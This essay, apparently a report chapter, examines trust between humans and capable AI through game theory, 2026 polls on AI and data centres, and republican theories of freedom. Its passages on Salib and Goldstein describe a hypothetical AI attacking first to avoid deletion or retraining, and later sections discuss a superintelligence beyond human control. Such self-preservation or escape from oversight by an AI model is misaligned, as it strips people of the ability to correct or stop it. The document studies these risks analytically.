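The AI would do better to slow its own rise. Suppose it accepts a cap on its abilities, so that if it breaks its promise, the rulers can still fight it later and expect 0.4. They should now accept if

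0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) > 0.5,

and for that they need to be only more than 50 percent sure. The cap also makes betrayal less tempting, because the AI would have to fight for what it took. Powell (2006) argues that the kinds of commitment problem Fearon described share one basic mechanism, and a rapid shift in power is at its heart. Goldstein accordingly recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities, along with measuring them better.

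For the water board, fighting would mean ending the lease while the engineers could still run the system. If the members doubt the planner's promises, they may cancel the lease in the third year, even though the planner has done nothing wrong, because they won't be able to by the fifteenth. If the engineers were kept in practice, the board could still cancel later, so the members would need much less faith in the planner to keep using it.

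### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their makers don't want. The law lets an owner delete or retrain such an AI at will. The AI can't achieve its goals if that happens, so it has a motive to strike first. The humans can foresee this, which gives them a further reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the result with invented payoffs:

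| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI won't change its choice, because it already expects to be shut down.

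Promising AIs that nobody will delete them wouldn't help much either. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a right is a gift from humans, so humans would always be tempted to take it back, and the AIs would know it. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but if one destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. The rulers in the earlier example couldn't rely on the AI, and here the AI can't rely on the humans either. It might attack because it doubts their good intentions, even if the humans are sincere.

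Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and the two sides can make many of them. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. If both sides expect the trading to continue, they do better not to attack.

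People in this arrangement need to believe only that the AI can recognize its own interests, not that it means well. This is a great advantage because sincerity is so hard to prove. But the arrangement would more readily lead people to tolerate the AI than to endorse it, since those who leave an AI alone because war would do too much harm may still wish it had never been built.

The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true if the discounting is very mild. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than a side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. The discount per trade might be far smaller if there were millions of trades a day, so the result could still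 hold, but only if both sides expect the relationship to last.

An AI that is rapidly getting stronger may have no such expectation. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from human work. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, mainly because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI might pay people to look after its servers so that it could do more valuable work.

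They acknowledge that the comparison may fail, because the lawyer has only so many hours but an AI can copy itself. If the AI ran short of something that people need to live, such as energy, it might lose more by keeping them alive than it gained from their work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states a more pessimistic view in its title. One objection on the forum page for *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is that people would be like ants living among humans, and that learning to bargain would do very little to help ants survive.

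There is some evidence that trade keeps the peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither study was one side about to stop needing the other, so both are more relevant to a period when people and AIs are fairly evenly matched than to what comes after.

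Salib and Goldstein would try to prolong that period by forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, requiring them to disclose how they use their computing power, and denying them rights to privacy and unlimited reproduction. These rules serve the same purpose as the cap that the rulers wanted. If they fail, the AI could become strong enough to ignore its contracts, perhaps by using its earnings from trade.

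Even if the trading system works as designed, it has two stable outcomes. Both sides trade if they expect each other to trade, and both attack if they expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could itself be a signal, perhaps one that requires sacrifice, that humans intend to cooperate. Trade reduces the trust needed for peace, but the two sides still need some trust before their first bargain.

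### Trusting the AI but not its owners

The planner may be sincere and still be unable to keep its promise, because the company can change it. Suppose the treasurer is 91 percent sure that the planner is sincere and 90 percent sure that the company will never retrain it to get more money out of the town. If these doubts are independent, he can be only about 82 percent sure that the town will get what the planner promised. That is just short of the five-sixths (about 83 percent) that the rulers needed, so the two doubts together are enough to make them fight, although neither would be alone.

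Evidence that reduces doubt about the planner may not reduce doubt about the company that owns it, and vice versa. A perfect interpretability test could show that the planner had no hidden aims, but a planner that faithfully did whatever its owner wanted would be more useful to a bad owner. A contract that stopped the company from updating the planner without the board's approval would restrain the company but would not protect against a deceptive planner. Since many people distrust AI companies, better evidence about the planner might do little to reduce resistance to it.

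A company may also take risks that fall on others. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI benefits from replacing it with a better one, while the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company. So residents can reasonably worry about how the company handles a conflict with its AI, even if they have no quarrel with the company or the AI.

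Distrust of an AI's owners can be enough to make one state attack another's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals' survival is threatened by the AI if the state loses control of it, and by the state if it keeps control. Proof that the AI was perfectly obedient would therefore relieve the rivals' fear of the AI but strengthen their fear of the state that controls it.

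Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to begin with spying, then secretly tamper with the AI's training, and turn to open cyberattacks if that fails. As a last resort, they might bomb data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that fear of a rising rival can make such a plan tempting, but not that governments usually carry it out.

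*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff like this is unlikely to stay stable. For it to last, states would need to see one another's projects clearly and be able to disrupt them. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough to let rival governments in. Both conditions probably hold while training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but they may not later. A state that could no longer see what its rival was doing might assume the worst.

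A project has to fear sabotage if even one capable state thinks it too dangerous, so it has to satisfy its most suspicious rival. If leaders are anything like the Americans in *Price of Peace*, that rival will be the hardest to reassure. But the threat of sabotage gives states a way to demand inspections, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that inspectors could distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

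A leading state might try to calm its rivals by promising to respect their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how it could make such a promise credible, for example by writing the principle into its AI's model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend, so rivals would have to verify the AI itself as well as read the document. They would also have to believe that the state wouldn't rewrite the document once it was safe from attack. In effect, the state would be asking them to be patient now in exchange for a benefit later, so they would have good reason to ask for some control from the start, such as a joint off-switch.

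## How the public regards AI today, and how it behaves

A state that fears a powerful AI can threaten the project or demand inspections, but most people can only answer pollsters, choose which products to use, and vote. In 2026, Americans used AI more than before but told pollsters they had little trust in it, and in November many of them voted against data centers.

### What Americans tell pollsters

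Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. It found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. Eleven months earlier, the figures were 44 and 38 percent. Some of the rise in the first figure probably came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent.

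Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey released under the same title on 30 September, followed the summer's disclosures of break-ins by AI agents. Fifty-three percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, a share the incidents seem not to have changed. But 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Only 24 percent had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

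People can distrust AI companies and still credit them with good aims. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether the companies were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. 78 percent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 71 percent said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 percent said yes to both. A company that pointed to its medical research would therefore be telling many of its critics something they already believed.

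*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. Few people would call human control unimportant when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans have control. The water board's planner would be under human control if the software company could change its instructions at will, but that wouldn't reassure the treasurer.

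Quinnipiac's September question did include a trade-off. It asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86 percent were in favour. Slower development is fairly easy for most respondents to accept, though, because they don't know what they would be giving up.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Support for holding AI back depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included a question about the pace of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults commissioned by Politico and conducted from 13 to 15 September.

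| Poll in 2026 | For restraint | Against restraint | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Pew Research Center | 63% "too quickly" | 19% right pace, 2% too slowly | 16% |
| September, Politico, from The Blaze | 48% pause | 31% continue | 22% |
| September, Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times | 55% slowing is good | 13% slowing is bad | the rest |
| October, AP-NORC, from the Los Angeles Times | 64% "too fast" | 27% about right, 8% too slow | not given |

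Although 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast, only 48 percent chose a pause when the alternative was to carry on. In September, Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 percent chose. Another 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. A campaigner who cites the 64 percent as support for a halt is therefore claiming too much, and so is a company that cites the 48 percent as evidence of an evenly divided public, since few people wanted AI to go faster in any poll that asked.

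Offering a middle option also changes how harmful people seem to think AI is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a summer survey of 1,320 adults, in which 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative, 18 percent expected it to be positive, and 35 percent said it would be equally positive and negative. Quinnipiac did not offer its respondents that last answer. The two questions differ in other ways too, so the percentages aren't comparable. Changes over time within one survey are a better guide. Semafor reports that the share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

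### More use, and no less worry

Use has grown over the same period. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and that 27 percent used AI every day. The researchers surveyed 5,154 people online without drawing a random sample, which could inflate the 72 percent figure. But Quinnipiac, which calls random telephone numbers, found a similar level of use in March, when 27 percent of people volunteered that they had never used AI tools.

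In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Use is also not always voluntary, since 31 percent of employed adults said their job required it. A count of users therefore includes both enthusiasts and people who may only be going along with what their manager expects.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why worried people keep using AI. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Between April and July 2025, the team studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, recruiting mainly daily chatbot users. Participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them, observed them in their homes and offices, and spoke to them again later.

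Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. They said it helped them finish tasks, think clearly, understand their feelings and deal with other people. Fewer said it helped them with large institutions, although one father in Singapore felt better able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son.

These gains seemed to matter more to them than mistakes did. A business owner the study calls Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using AI because she believed it had done much more important things for her, such as helping her leave a religious cult.

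The study doesn't report how large this effect is, and it can't show that feeling more capable causes people to use AI more. Someone who had given up chatbots after a failure like Rhonda's would not have qualified as a daily user. People may also form a habit first and explain it by its benefits later. A stronger test would be to follow new users for a year and check whether those who felt most capable after the first month were the most likely to continue, regardless of the errors they had encountered.

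Participants in the study who felt more capable in their own lives generally did not feel more able to affect the labour market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and care worker in Germany, used AI but felt powerless about what it would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. In the terms of non-obstruction, AI had probably raised her attainable utility for several everyday goals, but not for the goal of influencing how AI develops.

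### Using AI every day and voting to limit it

Elsa could use a chatbot and vote to restrict AI companies without contradicting herself. Suppose the water board's town has 10,000 residents, and a chatbot is worth $20 a month to each of them. Suppose also that each user makes the company a little more powerful, and that the influence the town loses as a result would be worth $50 a month in total, if people could put a price on it, or half a cent per resident.

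A resident who uses the chatbot gains $20 and loses half a cent's worth of influence, whatever her neighbours do. But if all 10,000 residents use it, each gains $20 and loses $50 worth of influence. Giving it up alone would protect almost none of her influence, so she does best to use it while she can and vote for a limit that binds everybody, just as a driver may sensibly drive to work and vote for a congestion charge.

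She may also object to uses of AI other than her own. In the Rutgers survey, 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised about hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80 percent would refuse a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and set their tasks and schedule. She stays in charge when a chatbot drafts a letter for her, but an AI supervisor would direct her work, even if both ran on the same model.

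### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to data centres is the most visible public action against AI, but it is a poor measure of opposition to AI itself. Annenberg's surveys found that the share of adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. Nearly all the respondents took part both times, so the change is unlikely to come from a difference in sample (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Over the same period, their expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

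Heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as much as non-users do. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Yet 64 percent of non-users and 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data centre. Heavy users get the same chatbot wherever the servers are, and they would rather have the noise in another town.

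In March, Quinnipiac found people opposed to a local AI data centre by 65 to 24 percent. It then asked the opponents about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72 percent, water use for 64 percent and noise for 41 percent. Quinnipiac did not ask about the power of AI companies, so these answers don't measure how common that objection is.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters approved 44 local measures restricting data centres, as Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports, and 21 of these were in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The Ohio measures included 11 bans, which passed with an average of about 73 percent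 of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Piqua, voters also removed the mayor and two other commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) describes.

People mostly gave the familiar local reasons, though WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also mentions officials who were not open about projects. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, told WOWO that she did not oppose AI but objected to tax incentives for developers and to the public's limited chances to comment, which are complaints about fairness. Navigator Research tested two arguments about data centres and found far more support for building them with protections for consumers and the environment (a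 net 44 points in favour) than for slowing or stopping construction (a net 4 points). Better terms could probably win over some opponents.

Whether these votes count as resistance depends on what voters gave up. Ohio's Chamber of Commerce, which favours the industry, credits data centres with 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025. A town that bans them may therefore lose jobs and tax revenue, but many voters expected the ban to lower their bills, so they may not have seen it as a sacrifice.

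Austin Baurichter, an organiser of a campaign to ban large data centres throughout Ohio, is a clearer case. He told WVXU (*2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026) that he would "gladly relinquish" whatever part of his internet connection was necessary. That is only a statement, but his group's volunteers have been gathering signatures since April. They had about 150,000 in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000.

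AI seldom decided people's votes for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank critical of national bans, cites an October poll in which less than 1 percent named AI and data centres as the most important issue. Both findings can be true because voters can consider several issues major when they can name only one as the most important. The economy came first for most people, and data centres mattered partly because people linked them to their electricity bills.

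### An AI in the cabinet

Albania's virtual minister, Diella, is the best-known case of an AI being given public office. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of procurement. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and protested noisily in parliament while a recorded speech by Diella played.

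The sequence fits the distinction Americans draw between a tool and an authority, but is weak evidence for that distinction. An opposition party would probably have attacked any plan Rama proposed to clean up procurement. The arrest of Diella's designers also makes it hard to tell how many Albanians objected to an AI holding office and how many objected to the people running it. A fairer test would need a government that its opponents trusted, but such a government would have less reason to appoint an AI to prevent corruption.

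### Whether trust in government explains the differences

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Trust in government may explain some of the difference. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore who took part in Beacock and colleagues' study, treated AI strictly as a tool and was confident that his government would regulate it for the good of society.

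But trust can't be the whole explanation. In the same Pew survey, 22 percent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans, yet about half of people in both countries were mainly concerned about AI. Countries also differ in wealth, the age of their populations and what technology has recently done for them, and a comparison of 25 countries can't separate these influences.

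In the United States, confidence in AI seems to depend partly on who is in charge of the country. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in the Rutgers surveys had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, this had fallen to 44 percent of Democrats and risen to 56 percent of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Both parties had seen the same AI systems improve, but the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. In CBS News' May poll, 52 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats thought that government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. The change of president had less effect on the rules people wanted, since 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans still favoured strict regulation.

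### What the answers can test

The surveys can test some of the factors that might make people resent a powerful AI, most directly the wish for human control. Quinnipiac asked in March how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both and 14 percent wanted only a human. Those who wanted both may have thought that two readers would catch more than one, so their answer doesn't prove that they valued human involvement for itself. The 14 percent are better evidence of that, because they preferred the reader they had just been told was less accurate, though some of them may not have believed it.

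Many people fear that AI will take jobs, but fewer fear for their own. In the same poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that their own job might become obsolete. In the robot-replacement experiments, people judged the loss of their own job differently from the loss of someone else's, so if more people came to fear for their own jobs, public attitudes might change in ways that today's answers don't show.

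Polls provide strong but limited evidence on trust in AI's owners. People distrust the companies' leaders, suspect them of wanting power, and worry more about human misuse than about AI agents acting alone. But no pollsters described the same AI to everyone and varied only its owner, so the polls don't measure how much of the hostility to AI is hostility to its owners. Nor did pollsters ask about an AI that, like the planner, had behaved well for years and left people with less say.

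### Answers about a superintelligence

Pollsters have also asked about AI far more capable than today's. Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns for limits on such systems, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Asked who should decide how expert-level and superhuman AI develops, respondents put scientific organisations and government regulators ahead of the companies building it.

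These answers are weak guides to what people would do if such an AI arrived. Respondents have to imagine it, and one may picture a cure for cancer and another a robot army. Refusing it in a survey also has no consequences. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, but it was also easier to refuse hypothetical guests by letter than to turn away a polite couple in person.

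A superintelligence might benefit from the same difference, especially if refusing it meant giving up a treatment for a sick child. But general opinions may also give little warning of resistance to something specific. Annenberg's respondents hardly changed their general view of AI in four months, but their opposition to a nearby data centre rose by 12 points.

People's behavior also depends on what they are able to do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night, and that there was nothing he could do to control AI. He might well vote to ban self-driving trucks if his state held a vote, but without one he may keep driving until they arrive, even though his opinion of them would be the same in both cases.

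## Whether a kind but unchecked AI should be welcomed

Polls can show that most people want humans to control AI, but not whether they are right to want it. Suppose everyone is sure the planner is sincere. It now runs the town's roads, clinics and courts as well as its water, and it treats everyone well, but nobody could stop it if it ever decided not to. The chair of the board sees nothing left to object to, while the treasurer still objects but finds it hard to say why.

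In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would make people unfree no matter how kind it was, so we should not want one. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that losing some freedom to the right kind of ruler might not be so bad.

### The horse and its rider

Both start from the work of Philip Pettit, the leading modern philosopher of republicanism, a tradition of thought about liberty unrelated to the American party. Pettit thinks the common view that people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want leaves something out. He imagines a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes but could pull on the reins at any moment. Nothing holds the horse back, but it can go where it pleases only because the rider allows it.

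Pettit calls the rider's position domination. In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. If the lease lets the software company cut off the hill district's water without asking anyone, the company meets all three conditions, because it can interfere, nothing forces it to consider what the residents want, and water affects many of their choices, such as whether to open a café.

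By contrast, the board may ration the hill's water without dominating anyone. For Pettit, interference is arbitrary if those who interfere can do so as they please, without having to follow the affected people's interests as those people judge them. A board that must hear appeals, and that voters can remove, doesn't have that freedom. Pettit's test is whether people can effectively contest a decision that ignores their interests or ideas. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his earlier wording, from 1996, that the powerful party can interfere "with impunity and at will". He later described arbitrary interference as interference that the person affected doesn't control.

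He also offers a rough check called the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. A café owner on the hill who laughs at the company representative's jokes because she fears losing her water would fail the test. It measures whether people feel dominated, so it shows whether they are dominated only if they judge their situation accurately.

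### Why kindness doesn't help

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.

It follows that they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. The first premise is hard to deny, and the second seems to follow from Pettit's definition of freedom, so most of the dispute is about the third. Sparrow supports it with an assumption he finds throughout the superintelligence literature, that such an AI could outwit any humans who tried to limit its power. Researchers try to make AI friendly because they expect no other protection from it. If they are right, people would survive only because the AI wanted them to.

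One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was in our interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator, because power used for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

The AI could instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can serve as a tool. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful listen to arguments and that people can check them when arguments fail. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Even if the planner consulted the hill's residents every summer and always did as they asked, it would be doing so by choice, because they couldn't force it to.

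The objection that gives Sparrow the most trouble is that engineers might build an AI that could never want to harm us. He first replies that this isn't enough, because the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. He then says that human freedom would survive if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. These answers don't fit together well, because even an AI designed that way could harm us if it wanted to. So either no design can prevent domination, or an AI doesn't dominate us merely because it could harm us if it wanted to.

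Sparrow has other doubts about such a design. He wonders whether something that can't form certain desires is really an agent, and whether anyone could impose the limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent might also lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't settle whether people should turn the AI down. Freedom is one of several things worth wanting, so other reasons might outweigh the second premise's reason against having a master. Sparrow partly accepts this, allowing that in some circumstances we perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists on seeing that prospect as a threat. With this argument, he identifies a drawback of the AI that its kindness doesn't remove, but he doesn't establish how serious the drawback is.

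### The same argument about God

Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. This God would interfere only for good reasons and might listen to people first, but nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Each of Sparrow's answers applies to God at least as well as to an AI. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, a conclusion Luck expects many people to resist.

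A committed republican could accept that it is foolish to hope for a perfectly good God. But most of us don't think so, and the comparison therefore suggests that we don't value freedom from domination above everything else.

The comparison is less helpful to someone deciding whether to build an AI, since nobody has to decide whether to create God. Luck's God is also good by definition, while an AI is only as good as its engineers manage to make it.

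Luck also asks whether we should hope that no wise and benevolent alien civilisation exists that could interfere with us if it chose. He finds this hope suspect, and it does sound petty. But the treasurer could be delighted that the aliens exist and still prefer that they not have control of his town. Similarly, he would like the planner to go back to printing proposals, not to be destroyed.

Luck also replies that we should not want complete freedom. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI gives humanity wonderful technology, people become decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates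 people. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as we can be while leaving room for a ruler that would interfere only when this was right.

The AI in this story protects the aliens, though, and republicans have always allowed the law to stop people from attacking others. If the town tried to take the whole river, a court could stop it to protect the farmers downstream, and both sides could appeal. Luck's case needs an uncontrolled ruler only because all of humanity has agreed to the crime, so no human court is left to prevent it. That could happen, but it is a narrow reason for accepting an AI that also has power over everything else.

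Luck supports his view with the everyday example of parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents must have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and closeness. But she also wants the arrangement that dominates them least. Children also grow up, and in most countries the authorities can step in if a parent is cruel, whereas people might never outgrow a superintelligence and nobody would be able to step in. Luck says that benevolent domination of children may be permissible when the same treatment of adults is not, and he uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

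In a short reply, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if we understand how the AI works and even more so if we don't. If the planner closed a school and defended the decision with reasons nobody in town could follow, residents couldn't tell whether it was the ruler Luck hopes for or one that had gone wrong. Luck admits he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

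### A ruler that can't change its mind

Suppose engineers did manage to fix the planner's motives for good. Whether it would still dominate the town depends on what they fixed.

The engineers might have built the planner to pursue a fixed result. In its first year, the town votes for a formula that shares water by population, and the engineers make the planner unable to pursue any other goal. Twenty years later, the hill has a hospital and needs more water. The planner isn't cruel or moody, so residents aren't subject to its whims, but they can't persuade it to change the formula. The people who chose the formula held the arbitrary power, and some of them may be dead. The case resembles Turner's dictator with its makers' initial values, and it fails Pettit's test because nobody can contest the decision.

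Or the engineers might have made the planner permanently obedient, so that it must carry out whatever the residents decide after a fair hearing. The residents can still change their minds about water. It seems odd to say that this planner dominates them. Sparrow's worry about what it could do if it wanted to has little force here, because the residents control what it does and it can't take that control from them. The hill district might still complain that the valley has more votes, but that complaint would be against its neighbours rather than the planner.

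Luck wants neither version. His AI has to be able to overrule everyone when that is right, so engineers would have to make its commitment to the right reasons permanent. He doesn't think this threatens its agency, and he makes a good point against Sparrow: a decent person can't form the desire to torture a child for fun, and she is still an agent. But someone would first have to decide what the right reasons were, and any mistake would be as permanent as the water formula.

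### People who already have a master

Sparrow notes that many women and many employees know what it is like to live under someone who can interfere in their lives at will. They learn to guess what the person wants and how to avoid annoying that person. Sparrow uses their experience to show what is wrong with domination, but it is also relevant to what people would give up by welcoming a kind but unchecked AI.

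A live-in carer who may stay in the country only while she keeps her job is in her employer's power. He has never threatened her, but they both know he could have her sent home. A kind but unchecked AI that would stop him from doing so would replace him as her master, and would be a safer one. The chair of a water board, who has no such employer, would have a master for the first time. The chair would therefore lose more freedom than the carer, who may have good reason to welcome the AI.

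An employee might regret exchanging her employer's domination for an AI's, for two reasons. Pettit allows that domination varies in intensity and extent, and an AI that ran everything could interfere in far more of her choices than an employer can. She could also never leave or outlive the AI, as she can hope to do with her employer. She would gain only if the AI restrained her employer. A gentle AI that left human affairs alone could dominate her in Pettit's sense without reducing her employer's power. If her employer or his friends controlled the AI, she would be worse off than before.

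A law that let her change jobs without losing her visa would free her from her employer without giving her a new master, so she should prefer the law if she can get it. For people under a brutal dictator, with no realistic hope of changing the law, Sparrow's argument gives little reason to refuse a kind AI, because they have hardly any of the freedom that the AI would take away.

The example is also awkward for Luck. Many countries once gave a husband legal control of his wife's property. Some husbands must have used this power wisely and always for their wives' good, but we don't usually think this justified the law. If an AI may hold such power over adults because it is wise and good, it is hard to see why a wise and good husband may not hold it over his wife.

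One answer is that a superintelligence might be reliable enough, unlike any husband. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts partly because no group of people has ever had the necessary knowledge, and that a superintelligence might have it. Rost also cites David Estlund's reply to such claims, that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give anyone the right to be their boss. For example, a wife could accept that her husband was the better investor and still object that this didn't entitle him to control her money.

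### The family pet

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers gaining control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak liked the idea. He told a conference in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time", according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had begun feeding his dog steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat others as he hoped to be treated. Fortune (2015) reported that the thought of AI in charge had scared him at first but now comforted him. He may no longer hold that view. By 2023 he wanted a human to be responsible for what AI creates, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*.

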